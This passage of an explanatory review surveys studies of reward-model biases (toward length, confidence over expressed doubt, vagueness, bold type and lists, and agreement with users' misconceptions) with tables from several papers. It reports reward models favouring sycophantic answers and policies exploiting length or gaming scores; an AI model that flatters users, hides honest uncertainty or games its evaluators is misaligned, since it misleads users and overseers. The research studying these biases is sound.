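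DeBERTa is also much less accurate than the others. It scores 26.4% on RewardBench 2, barely above guessing, while the recent models score between 69.8% and 89.4%. A reward model that can't follow the arithmetic can use little besides surface features to judge an answer. Low accuracy can't fully explain the older pattern, though, because the models that Zhao and colleagues trained were about 71% accurate and still tended to favor longer answers.

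### Does padding explain the drop?

The verbose solutions differ from the concise ones in more than length. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote them, and a model that small may make reasoning errors or add irrelevant material when tripling a solution's length. Fein and colleagues describe checking the answers before the rewrite but not after it. The concise solutions weren't rewritten, so any other traces the rewriter leaves appear only in the verbose ones. RATE's double rewrite would have put those traces in both sets of solutions. Any of these flaws could lower a verbose solution's score even if the reward model doesn't penalize length.

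One result suggests that slips aren't the main cause. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates verbose solutions from concise ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. Accuracy with verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Accuracy with concise solutions changed by less than one percentage point for all four recent models. If the reward models had mainly been penalising slips, the direction would probably have carried information about correctness, and removing it would have lowered accuracy with concise solutions too.

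This test can't separate length from other features that the rewrites share, such as repetition or a lecturing tone. It is also less informative about Skywork-Llama-8B. That model's accuracy with verbose solutions rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%, which wasn't statistically significant, and errors in the rewrites could explain a good part of its smaller drop.

The results were different for unpadded solutions. Fein and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K questions, then correlated score with length within each question. The correlation was +0.30 for DeBERTa, but between −0.02 and +0.03 for the four recent models. If these models penalized every extra word, their correlations should have been clearly negative. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had the largest drop in the first experiment, had a correlation of +0.03.

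The penalty may apply only to extreme length, and few of the 64 solutions are likely to be nearly three times as long as the others. Or the extra words in an ordinary solution may improve it enough to offset a penalty. The correlation also covers both correct and incorrect solutions, so a difference in their typical lengths could hide a small bias in either direction.

The bias seems to matter little when the recent models are used to choose among ordinary solutions. When each reward model's highest-scoring solution was taken from the 64, removing the model's length direction changed the share of correct picks by at most 0.2 points for the recent models and raised it from 32.8% to 36.4% for DeBERTa. The recent models clearly give lower scores to padded rewrites, but there is little sign that they do the same to longer mathematics solutions in general.

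### How one model can reward length and penalise verbosity

The results for Skywork-Llama-8B seem contradictory. It penalised the verbose solutions, yet its scores correlate positively with length (+0.267) across all the answers in RewardBench 2. The contrast is greater for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had a drop of 25 points on GSM8K and a correlation of +0.369 on RewardBench 2.

Part of the explanation is that the RewardBench 2 figures pool answers to different prompts, which can inflate the correlation. Pooling made a large difference when Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The absolute correlation between score and length, averaged over the five reward models, was 0.32 with the answers pooled and 0.10 within prompts. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the within-prompt correlation was −0.06. But for Skywork-Llama-8B it was still +0.13, so pooling doesn't fully explain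 that model's behaviour.

Content probably explains the rest. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each necessary step in a solution and subtracts 0.2 points for every 100 words. A fragment with one step in 50 words scores 0.9, and a full solution with three steps in 150 words scores 2.7. If the full solution is padded to 450 words without another step, its score falls to 2.1. This reward model penalises every word, but its scores would still correlate positively with length in any collection where longer answers tend to be more complete.

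Recent reward models may still misjudge length in chat. In the *BiasReducer* study by Liu and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, which belongs to the same series as three of the models in the table, rarely agreed with people when they chose the shorter answer. Even allowing for mistaken votes, a model with a general preference for brevity would be unlikely to do so badly on those pairs.

### Length or information?

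Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer a more general account. They propose that an evaluator's view of an answer's quality depends on the sum of two quantities:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Repeating a paragraph adds almost nothing to information mass, whereas a new example adds a good deal. On this account, long answers win mainly because they usually contain more information.

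Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge rather than a trained reward model. It compared GPT-4's ordinary answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with answers GPT-4 had written under various instructions. Repeating an answer three times left its information mass unchanged and pushed its win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. When the instructions asked for more or less detail without making the answers worse in other ways, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%.

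These results are good evidence that word count alone didn't drive GPT-4's verdicts, but the account is less useful for prediction. Entropy doesn't distinguish useful details from useless ones, so the account relies on desirability to do so. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the evaluator will accept the answer, which is close to the outcome they want to explain. For example, the verbose GSM8K solutions probably have a higher information mass than the concise ones, since they add explanation and context. The account can attribute DeBERTa's preference for the verbose solutions to their information and AllenAI-Llama-8B's penalty to their lower desirability, but it couldn't have predicted which model would prefer them and which would penalize them.

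LLM judges seem to agree much more about missing content than about padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer had extra filler and pairs in which one answer had lost part of its content. All five preferred the complete answer to the truncated one, with an accuracy of 88% to 100%, but they disagreed about filler. On a scale where 0 is neutral and positive values favor the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. It helps to test padding and content separately, because a test that mixed the two kinds of pair would have found a preference for length in all five judges.

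### A question with a one-word answer

A reply to a simple factual question needs almost nothing beyond the answer itself. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model ranks the shortest correct answer first.

His method also shows where in an answer the score changes. A reward model produces an output at every token, but standard training uses only the output at the last one, so the earlier outputs are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds two terms to the training loss that push each earlier output toward the expected final score:

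r(x, first k tokens of y) ≈ expected value of r(x, y), given those tokens

One term moves each output toward the final score, and the other moves it toward the next token's output. After training, a fall in the output partway through an answer means the latest words have lowered the predicted final score.

Nikulkov trained such a reward model from Qwen3-32B, using a public preference dataset from Skywork. He then used it to score five answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?"

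- "Rome" received the highest final score.
- "It is Rome" lost points for its opening words, then gained sharply when the name appeared, but still finished below "Rome".
- "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" lost points when the addition began and recovered only some of them once it proved to be accurate.
- "Rome, GA", which names a city in the American state of Georgia, lost points for its ending.
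- "Rome, also known as The City of Love" also lost points, because the nickname is wrong.

The third answer is the most interesting for Hu and colleagues' account because it is true and contains more information than "Rome". It should therefore score higher unless an unrequested fact counts as a flaw, as it apparently does for this question and this reward model.

The example involves only one question and one reward model, so it can't show how common the pattern is. The extra loss terms might also have contributed to the result. The model picked the preferred answer in test pairs about as often as a standard model trained on the same data (93.6% compared with 93.5%), but the two could still score short answers differently.

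### When the longer answer is better

A reward model that penalizes length will make mistakes when a prompt calls for a fuller answer. Bu and colleagues note that people usually want more detail when they ask a model to "explain to me like I'm five", but want a direct reply when they ask what gives garlic its spice.

They compared their standard reward model with versions they trained with two existing length corrections. One correction alters the training data, and the other, ODIN, changes the model's design. The table shows how often each reward model disagreed with the human choice.

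| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Data correction | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% | 59.1% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% | 57.9% |

Both corrections removed the positive correlation, but they more than doubled the error rate on length-sensitive pairs and lowered overall accuracy. The corrected models also made more errors on length-sensitive pairs than on length-neutral ones, whereas the standard model made fewer. This is more direct evidence of overcorrection than the GSM8K experiment, because the reward models share a base model and dataset and differ only in the correction.

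The effect also appeared in policies trained with these reward models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with ODIN won 26% of comparisons and lost 40% against the policy trained with the standard reward model on length-sensitive prompts. On length-neutral prompts, it won 30% and lost 22%. *Judging the Judges* found GPT-4o to be nearly neutral about filler, so a bias toward length in the judge is a less likely explanation for the gap.

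The error rates by type of pair call for some caution because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by an independent judgement of what each prompt required. Some of the longer answers may have won because they were more accurate, and some votes for them were probably mistakes. Any method that makes a reward model less likely to pick longer answers will tend to raise its errors on pairs where the longer answer won. The fall in overall accuracy is therefore a better sign that the corrections removed something useful. That fall was only three to four points, on a dataset where the standard model was right just 62% of the time.

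Bu and colleagues add that in their preliminary experiments, some combinations of model and dataset didn't lead policies to exploit length. The standard model's 64% error rate on length-neutral pairs may therefore be unusually high, even for an older type of reward model.

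## Do reward models prefer hedged answers or confident ones?

Reward models usually give lower scores to answers that admit doubt, but they often give higher scores to vague answers. People call both kinds "hedged", so they can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### Doubt and vagueness

If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the answer "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" expresses doubt but still makes a claim that the user can check. The answer "Australia's choice of capital reflects a range of historical and political considerations" expresses no doubt, but it is hard to fault because it never names a city.

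Linguists call expressions such as "maybe", "I think" and "certainly" epistemic markers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people use them. Some, such as "I am sure that", strengthen the speaker's commitment to a claim, while others, such as "might", weaken it. Their meaning is imprecise. In the studies it cites, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge to be polite to someone of higher status, or to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. The same words can therefore express either real doubt or politeness in the text that reward models learn from.

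### An early test with words of doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) used OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" This is the same older reward model that preferred padded solutions to school mathematics problems. The test used 183 pairs of questions and replies, with 30 phrasings that language models often produce.

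In a separate experiment, 25 people saw questions about obscure capitals with the beginning of an AI system's reply. They chose whether to rely on the system's answer or look up the capital themselves.

| Beginning of the reply | Mean reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Words of certainty | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Words of doubt | −1.86 | 9.5% |

Given these average scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a labeller would choose a reply expressing certainty over one expressing doubt 94% of the time. But plain statements scored 3.2 points higher than those with words of certainty, a larger gap than the 2.7 points between certainty and doubt, even though people relied on plain and certain replies about equally. Any comment on certainty therefore seems to have lowered the score. Length probably doesn't explain this, since the reward model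 tends to give longer text higher scores and the plain replies were presumably the shortest.

The main weakness is that the replies apparently consisted of the marker alone, such as "I think it's", and didn't name a capital city. The scores are therefore for unfinished sentences and can't show whether the model would rank a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for these markers in four preference datasets that OpenAssistant used to train the reward model. Words of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and words of certainty in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred doubtful text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with words of certainty. They also slightly preferred plain text to text with words of certainty.

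This tendency is small. If "9% less often" means a split of about 45 to 55, it corresponds to a score gap of 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. By comparison, the reward model's average scores for plain and doubtful replies differ by 5.9, though the unfinished replies may have exaggerated that difference.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that human annotators are biased against uncertainty, but the labels could also reflect correctness. When the researchers asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. If the preference data follow the same pattern, a labeller who cared only about correctness would also reject hedged answers more often than confident ones.

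### Confidence scores attached to identical answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of complete answers from RewardBench, added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and attached random scores to the answers, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Two copies of the same answer then differed only in the score at the end, which avoids the accidental changes that rewriting introduces.

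They tested the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 and the policy Tulu-2-DPO-7B, whose probabilities imply a score through the DPO formula. Both consistently preferred the copy of an answer with the higher number, whether that answer was chosen or rejected in the original pair. When the chosen answer had a low number and the rejected answer a high one, both picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

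Preferring high confidence is reasonable for a good answer but a fault for a bad one. However, a rejected answer in RewardBench isn't always false, so a high confidence score attached to it isn't always misplaced. Leng and colleagues also note that preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence scores. A reward model may therefore treat "Confidence: 9" as a quality rating, since it has had few examples from which to learn what the number means.

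This result is compatible with the DeBERTa scores. Leng and colleagues only compared answers with high numbers to answers with low ones, so an answer with no number might still score higher than either.

### What order should the scores have?

An evaluator can't judge a preference for confidence without also considering correctness. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model able to do the task should satisfy

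r(correct) ≥ r(correct, unsure) ≥ r(incorrect, unsure) ≥ r(incorrect)

A reward model should score hedged correct answers lower than confident ones, because hedging makes a true statement less useful. It should score hedged incorrect answers higher than confident ones, because the hedge warns the user. But a hedged correct answer should never score below an incorrect one.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments with people support the ordering that Fein and colleagues require. In later rounds of their game, participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored zero for looking the answer up. Multiplying these points by how often people relied on plain replies and on replies that expressed doubt gives an expected value for each kind of answer: +0.86 for correct, +0.10 for correct but unsure, −0.10 for incorrect but unsure and −0.86 for incorrect.

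The game's results also suggest that confident errors should carry a larger penalty than this simple scoring implies. Each participant played 50 rounds with feedback. In the first 20 rounds, one group received five correct answers expressed with doubt, and another received five wrong answers expressed with confidence. Outside those misleading rounds, the first group made the right choice 98% of the time, about as often as people who had seen no misleading replies. The second group did so 86% of the time. Each group had only 25 people, but the difference is large.

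### Doubtful correct answers against direct wrong ones

Fein and colleagues tested the ordering by changing the opening words of each answer. The direct version starts with "The answer is", and the unsure version starts with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They used both versions on about 27,000 multiple-choice questions from four collections, which cover school mathematics, academic subjects, varied reasoning tasks and factual questions with plausible wrong options.

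The table gives unweighted averages over the four collections for the same five reward models as in the length test. The first column is the second column plus the reported drop.

| Reward model | Direct correct beats direct wrong | Unsure correct beats direct wrong | Drop (points) | Unsure wrong beats direct wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 9.4 | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 | 5% |
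| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 22.6 | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 | 5% |

On average, all five models preferred direct wrong answers to unsure wrong ones, the opposite of what the ordering requires. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and collection was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the factual questions, where it preferred the unsure wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

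Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The two most accurate models then scored only slightly above chance, and the other three did worse. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped the least, but it was already at chance. A newer reward model can therefore be much better than an older one at recognizing correct answers and still penalize doubt more heavily.

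These results also matter for what a policy can gain by being honest about its doubts. Suppose its answer has a probability p of being correct. Adding words of doubt raises the expected reward only if

(1 − p) × [r(incorrect, unsure) − r(incorrect)] > p × [r(correct) − r(correct, unsure)]

The left side is the reward gained by expressing doubt when the answer is wrong, and the right side is the reward lost by expressing it when the answer is right. If the four scores in the required order are 3, 2, 1 and 0, expressing doubt raises the expected reward whenever p is below 0.5. But if "Canberra" scores 3, the unsure version 1, "Sydney" 1.5 and the unsure version of that −0.5, doubt lowers the reward by two points whether or not the answer is right, however unsure the policy is. Fein and colleagues report how often each version wins, not the size of the score gaps, but the three Skywork models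 preferred the direct version so consistently, for both correct and incorrect answers, that their average scores probably follow the second pattern.

Part of the penalty may come from the added words rather than the doubt they express. The unsure version is seven words longer, and in Nikulkov's example with the capital of Italy, even the neutral opening "It is" lowered the score. Testing a neutral opening of the same length would help separate the two effects. The test also used only one expression of doubt, and a fairly strong one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people relied on replies beginning "I'm not entirely certain, maybe it's" 0% of the time and on those beginning "I believe it's" 64% of the time. A reward model might also treat these phrases differently.

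### Does the penalty depend on what the reward model knows?

Preferring a cautious answer would be reasonable when a reward model can't identify the correct one. Fein and colleagues therefore separated the questions where each model ranked the plain answers correctly from those where it didn't. On the school mathematics questions, the three Skywork models preferred the correct answer stated directly to the correct answer stated with uncertainty at least 99.4% of the time in both groups, so this preference evidently didn't depend on whether they could identify the correct answer.

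AllenAI-Llama-8B did better on the factual questions. It preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, but only 23.5% when it couldn't. A reward model can thus learn to prefer hedged answers where it is less reliable. In mathematics, however, this model preferred the direct version 99.9% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 99.6% when it couldn't.

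In a second test, Fein and colleagues used labels instead of sentences. They attached "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then calculated the rank correlation between that label and whether the model had picked the correct answer without any label. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model preferred higher confidence exactly where it was right.

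| Reward model | Correlation between preferred label and correctness |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 |

Even the highest correlation is modest, so the preferred label is a poor guide to whether the reward model can identify the correct answer. But a low correlation isn't by itself evidence of a bias toward confidence. The test attached every label to a correct answer, so a reward model that judged correctness perfectly would always prefer "high", and a correlation can't be calculated when the preferred label never varies.

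The two tests also rank the models differently. Skywork-Llama-8B has the highest correlation here but one of the largest penalties for the unsure sentence. A developer who tested a reward model only with confidence labels could miss how strongly it penalizes ordinary words of doubt.

### Vague answers to research questions

The evidence on vagueness comes mainly from one part of the five-feature study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. That part used 100 research questions, 78 written by people and the rest generated by the researchers. The vague answers covered many aspects without detail, while the specific ones went deeper into the most relevant aspect. The instructions asked for roughly equal lengths, so vagueness in this test doesn't mean padding.

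The reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, considerably more often than the human judges did. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

One question was about how researchers had studied generating clarification questions. The specific answer described the shift to language models such as BERT and GPT and explained how researchers train them on ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer called the topic "multifaceted" and listed eight themes, including "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", but said little about any of them. The human majority preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

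The vague answer in this example also has labeled headings, and the same reward models strongly favored structured answers in a separate test. Some of the apparent preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for structure. The instruction for the vague version also called for a wider range of topics, not just less detail, so a reader who wants an overview could reasonably prefer that version.

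The human labels are less noisy here than they were for length. The reported agreement rate of 85.7% implies that the three judges were unanimous on about 57% of pairs, compared with about one in six for length. But the judges were themselves researchers on the study, who presumably knew what they were testing and could probably recognize the vague version. Their agreement may partly reflect a shared view that research questions call for specific answers.

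Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims do well because they are harder to prove wrong, so labellers penalize them less. That would also explain why expressing doubt has the opposite effect, since it draws labellers' attention to the possibility that an answer may be wrong. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it measured the preference in trained reward models and not how labellers made their choices.

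All four reward models in this study learned from the same collection of preference data, so they may share a bias that other reward models lack. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, provide a hint about a newer series, Skywork-Reward-V2. They paired sound medical answers that differed in politeness, and noticed that the politer answers also tended to be less specific. An unmodified model from the series preferred the politer answer in only 40% of pairs.

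In the printed pair, the specific answer names caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes of a headache, but hedges with phrases such as "in many cases" and "could depend on". The politer answer offers sympathy and general advice. If the model's preference for the less polite answers is due to their content, it may favor specific answers even when they are tentative. But politeness, specificity and wording all vary together in these pairs, so we can't tell which one caused the preference.

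### Can an evasive answer beat a short correct one?

None of these experiments compares a short correct answer with an evasive paragraph like the one that never names Canberra. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two full-length answers, neither deliberately wrong. Fein and colleagues compared short responses that all committed to an answer.

When a question has a one-word answer, at least some recent reward models probably score the short answer higher than a longer one. In Nikulkov's example, much of the score came from naming the city, and a paragraph that never named it would not get that part of the score.

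A reward model is more likely to prefer an evasive answer when the question calls for an explanation. Length and detail often outweighed a factual error on RM-Bench's chat prompts, so they can plausibly outweigh a failure to commit to an answer, especially when the correct answer is so short that it looks incomplete. This is an inference, since the wrong answers on those prompts were specific rather than evasive.

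Answers that are non-committal because they admit doubt fare worst with reward models. In the test by Fein and colleagues, unsure correct answers always did somewhat worse than their direct versions, and they beat direct wrong answers only about half the time or less.

### "I don't know" and lists of candidates

A policy that isn't sure of the capital could also decline to answer, or reply "either Canberra or Sydney". None of the experiments above scored a complete answer of either kind. Zhou and colleagues' list of phrases includes "I don't know, maybe it's", but that introduces a guess. Fein and colleagues listed several candidates in some of their prompts, but the answers they scored named only one. Reward models in RM-Bench did well on refusals, but those were refusals of harmful requests, so they are little evidence of how a reward model scores refusals due to a lack of knowledge.

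Research on hand-written rewards suggests that one would need to measure how a reward model scores correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" relative to each other. *Honesty Is a Race* gives a policy 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of being correct scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it beats declining when p is above λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1, as *TIAR* (2026) points out for a similar scheme, and 75% when λ is 3. When λ is 0, declining never scores higher on average than guessing, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes common benchmarks and training on mathematics answers for this.

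Some designers score declining to answer below a wrong answer. On problems that have an answer, *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know", to discourage the policy from giving up too easily. On unanswerable problems, it rewards "I don't know" and gives a higher reward if the policy also identifies the missing information.

The same calculation works for a learned reward model. Declining gives a higher expected reward than answering when

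p < [r("I don't know") − r(incorrect)] / [r(correct) − r(incorrect)]

assuming that correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. If "Canberra" scores 3, "Sydney" 0.5 and "I don't know" 1, the threshold is 20%, so the policy should guess unless it is almost certainly wrong. If "I don't know" scores below "Sydney", the policy should always guess. Scoring three short replies to each of a few thousand questions would be enough to estimate this threshold. A fourth reply that named two candidates would show whether a reward model gives partial credit for including the right one.

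Knowing the threshold wouldn't fully predict what a policy learns. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the starting policy was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. With a threshold of 75%, it still answered 94% of problems after training, because its accuracy rose past the threshold within 40 steps. With a threshold of 90%, its accuracy didn't rise far enough, and the policy stopped answering almost entirely, declining even problems it had always solved before.

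## Which other features of style and manner do reward models reward?

Reward models also respond to formatting, agreement with the user, technical vocabulary and the order in which a question lists its options. These preferences vary a good deal between reward models. People share some of them, such as the preference for lists, but are much less fond of the jargon that reward models often accept.

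### Bold type, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tests for formatting bias simply by deleting the formatting. Several small language models answered prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each of six patterns, the researchers selected 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each without it. A reward model with no bias for or against the pattern should prefer the original about 50% of the time.

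The table shows the percentage of the time that each of five evaluators preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. The first three are reward models that score one answer at a time. Skywork-Critic is a generative model that compares two answers, and GPT-4 Turbo is an LLM judge.

| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
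| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

All five preferred bold type, but their other preferences mostly differed. FsfairX preferred the version without emojis in 85% of pairs, while Skywork-Critic almost always preferred the version with them. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, so ArmoRM may have no preference about lists or emojis. The preference for bold type isn't universal, since Zephyr, a policy whose probabilities imply a score through the DPO formula, preferred the bold version only 37.5% of the time.

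Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these differences to training data. FsfairX's preferences, for example, roughly match how often each pattern appears in the chosen and rejected answers it learned from. They could also induce a strong preference for bold type or lists with less than 1% of biased data. They credit ArmoRM's weaker format biases to its separate scores for several qualities, but this design evidently didn't help with bold type. OffsetBias, which was meant to correct other biases in FsfairX, has a weaker preference for bold type but a stronger one for lists.

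Deletion isolates the effect of some patterns better than others. Removing bold type leaves every word in place, but removing list markers may make a list awkward to read, and removing an affirmative phrase also shortens the answer. Because every original answer contained the pattern, the test also doesn't measure the effect of adding bold type to an answer that never had it.

These win rates also don't show how large the score differences are. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers about why leaves change color. The short answer is correct, while the long one, which has bold type and several paragraphs, invents an "autumn hormone" that turns leaves red. FsfairX scored the long answer at −3.031 and the short one at −3.047. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap of 0.016 means a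 50.4% chance that a labeller would pick the wrong answer, which is almost even. But best-of-n sampling would still select the wrong answer, and a win rate would count it as a full win.

### Formatting in pairs that nobody rewrote

Shinoda and colleagues also measured style effects without editing any answers. They split RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer had more or less of a feature than the worse one, then compared a reward model's accuracy on the two groups. The table shows the results for exclamation marks and paragraph breaks, in per cent.

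| Reward model | Better answer has more exclamation marks | Better answer has fewer | Better answer has more paragraph breaks | Better answer has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 90.8 | 71.1 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 94.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 97.9 | 90.7 | 97.8 | 93.9 |

In the deletion test, FsfairX preferred the version with exclamation marks in only 28.5% of pairs. Its accuracy on RewardBench is nevertheless 20 points higher when the better answer has more exclamation marks, probably because those answers also differ in other ways that FsfairX rewards, such as length. The deletion test is therefore better evidence about the exclamation marks themselves. Comparing accuracy in this way doesn't help with bold type, because accuracy was always 67% or 100% when the better answer had less of it, possibly because there were only three such pairs.

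The 70-billion-parameter model has fairly small gaps on RewardBench, but that benchmark may understate its bias. On RM-Bench, where correct and incorrect answers come in both plain and elaborate styles, Shinoda and colleagues found that its accuracy was 92.8% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 52.4% when the incorrect one did. The 2-billion-parameter model was less accurate overall but had a gap of almost the same size.

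More recently, Liu and colleagues collected pairs of unedited chatbot answers for *BiasReducer*. In each pair, the answer that the person rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown. The five reward models agreed with the person in 20.3% to 50.7% of the pairs, with a mean of 32.8%. The test can't separate the effect of formatting from that of length. The newer Skywork model was below the mean, so newer training data hasn't clearly solved the problem.

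Liu and colleagues also used JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that uses rewritten answers to test the effect of seven superficial qualities, including sentiment, assertiveness and appeals to authority. The five reward models picked the better answer in 57.8% to 73.9% of pairs, and the Skywork model did best. These averages don't show which qualities caused the errors.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy can mean flattering users, endorsing their opinions or repeating their factual errors. Reward models seem to handle flattery better than factual errors.

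Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human choices, and then a reward model's scores, favor answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH, Anthropic's preference dataset, and had GPT-4 record how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

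Labellers had a fairly mild preference for answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching those beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer they chose, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its language model Claude 2. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a common misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored an answer that agreed convincingly, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. It scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

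The 95% figure overstates the effect of agreement because the agreeing answers were also more detailed and polished than the bare corrections. Each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples according to another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details. The 45% figure is more informative because both answers gave reasons, though the agreeing answer still benefited from being selected this way.

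Crowd-workers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably when the misconception was harder. They had no stake in the user's belief, so they probably chose the agreeing answer because it was persuasive, not because they wanted agreement. More labels of this kind wouldn't necessarily fix the reward model.

Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model to select among 4,096 answers from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones. The reward model therefore often scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one. It did somewhat better when the researchers preceded the prompt with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, so how much it rewards agreement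 depends partly on what the user seems to want.

### Wrong suggestions on questions a reward model can answer

Fein and colleagues tested whether newer reward models favor agreement with the user, using the same four sets of multiple-choice questions as in their test of expressed uncertainty. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is Sydney" to the user's message and recorded which answer the reward model scored highest. They used only questions on which the model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion.

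This restriction matters because agreeing with a wrong suggestion isn't always a bias. A reward model that lacked information about Australia's capital might score "Sydney" highest even without the suggestion, or might reasonably use the user's opinion as evidence. If it scored "Canberra" highest until the user suggested Sydney, missing information is a less likely explanation for the error.

A simple model shows when a suggestion changes the result. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus b to any answer that matches the user's suggestion. A wrong suggestion then wins if

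b > r(correct) − r(suggested)

where both scores are those without the bonus. If "Canberra" scores 3 and "Sydney" 1.5, a bonus of 2 puts "Sydney" ahead, but a bonus of 1 doesn't. The test would detect only the larger bonus, so it can miss a weak bias toward agreement.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model agreed with the user. The last two columns cover wrong suggestions in two of the four collections.

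| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong, school mathematics | Wrong, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 | 86.9 | 58.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 | 59.6 | 33.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 | 25.2 | 19.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 | 75.6 | 26.5 |
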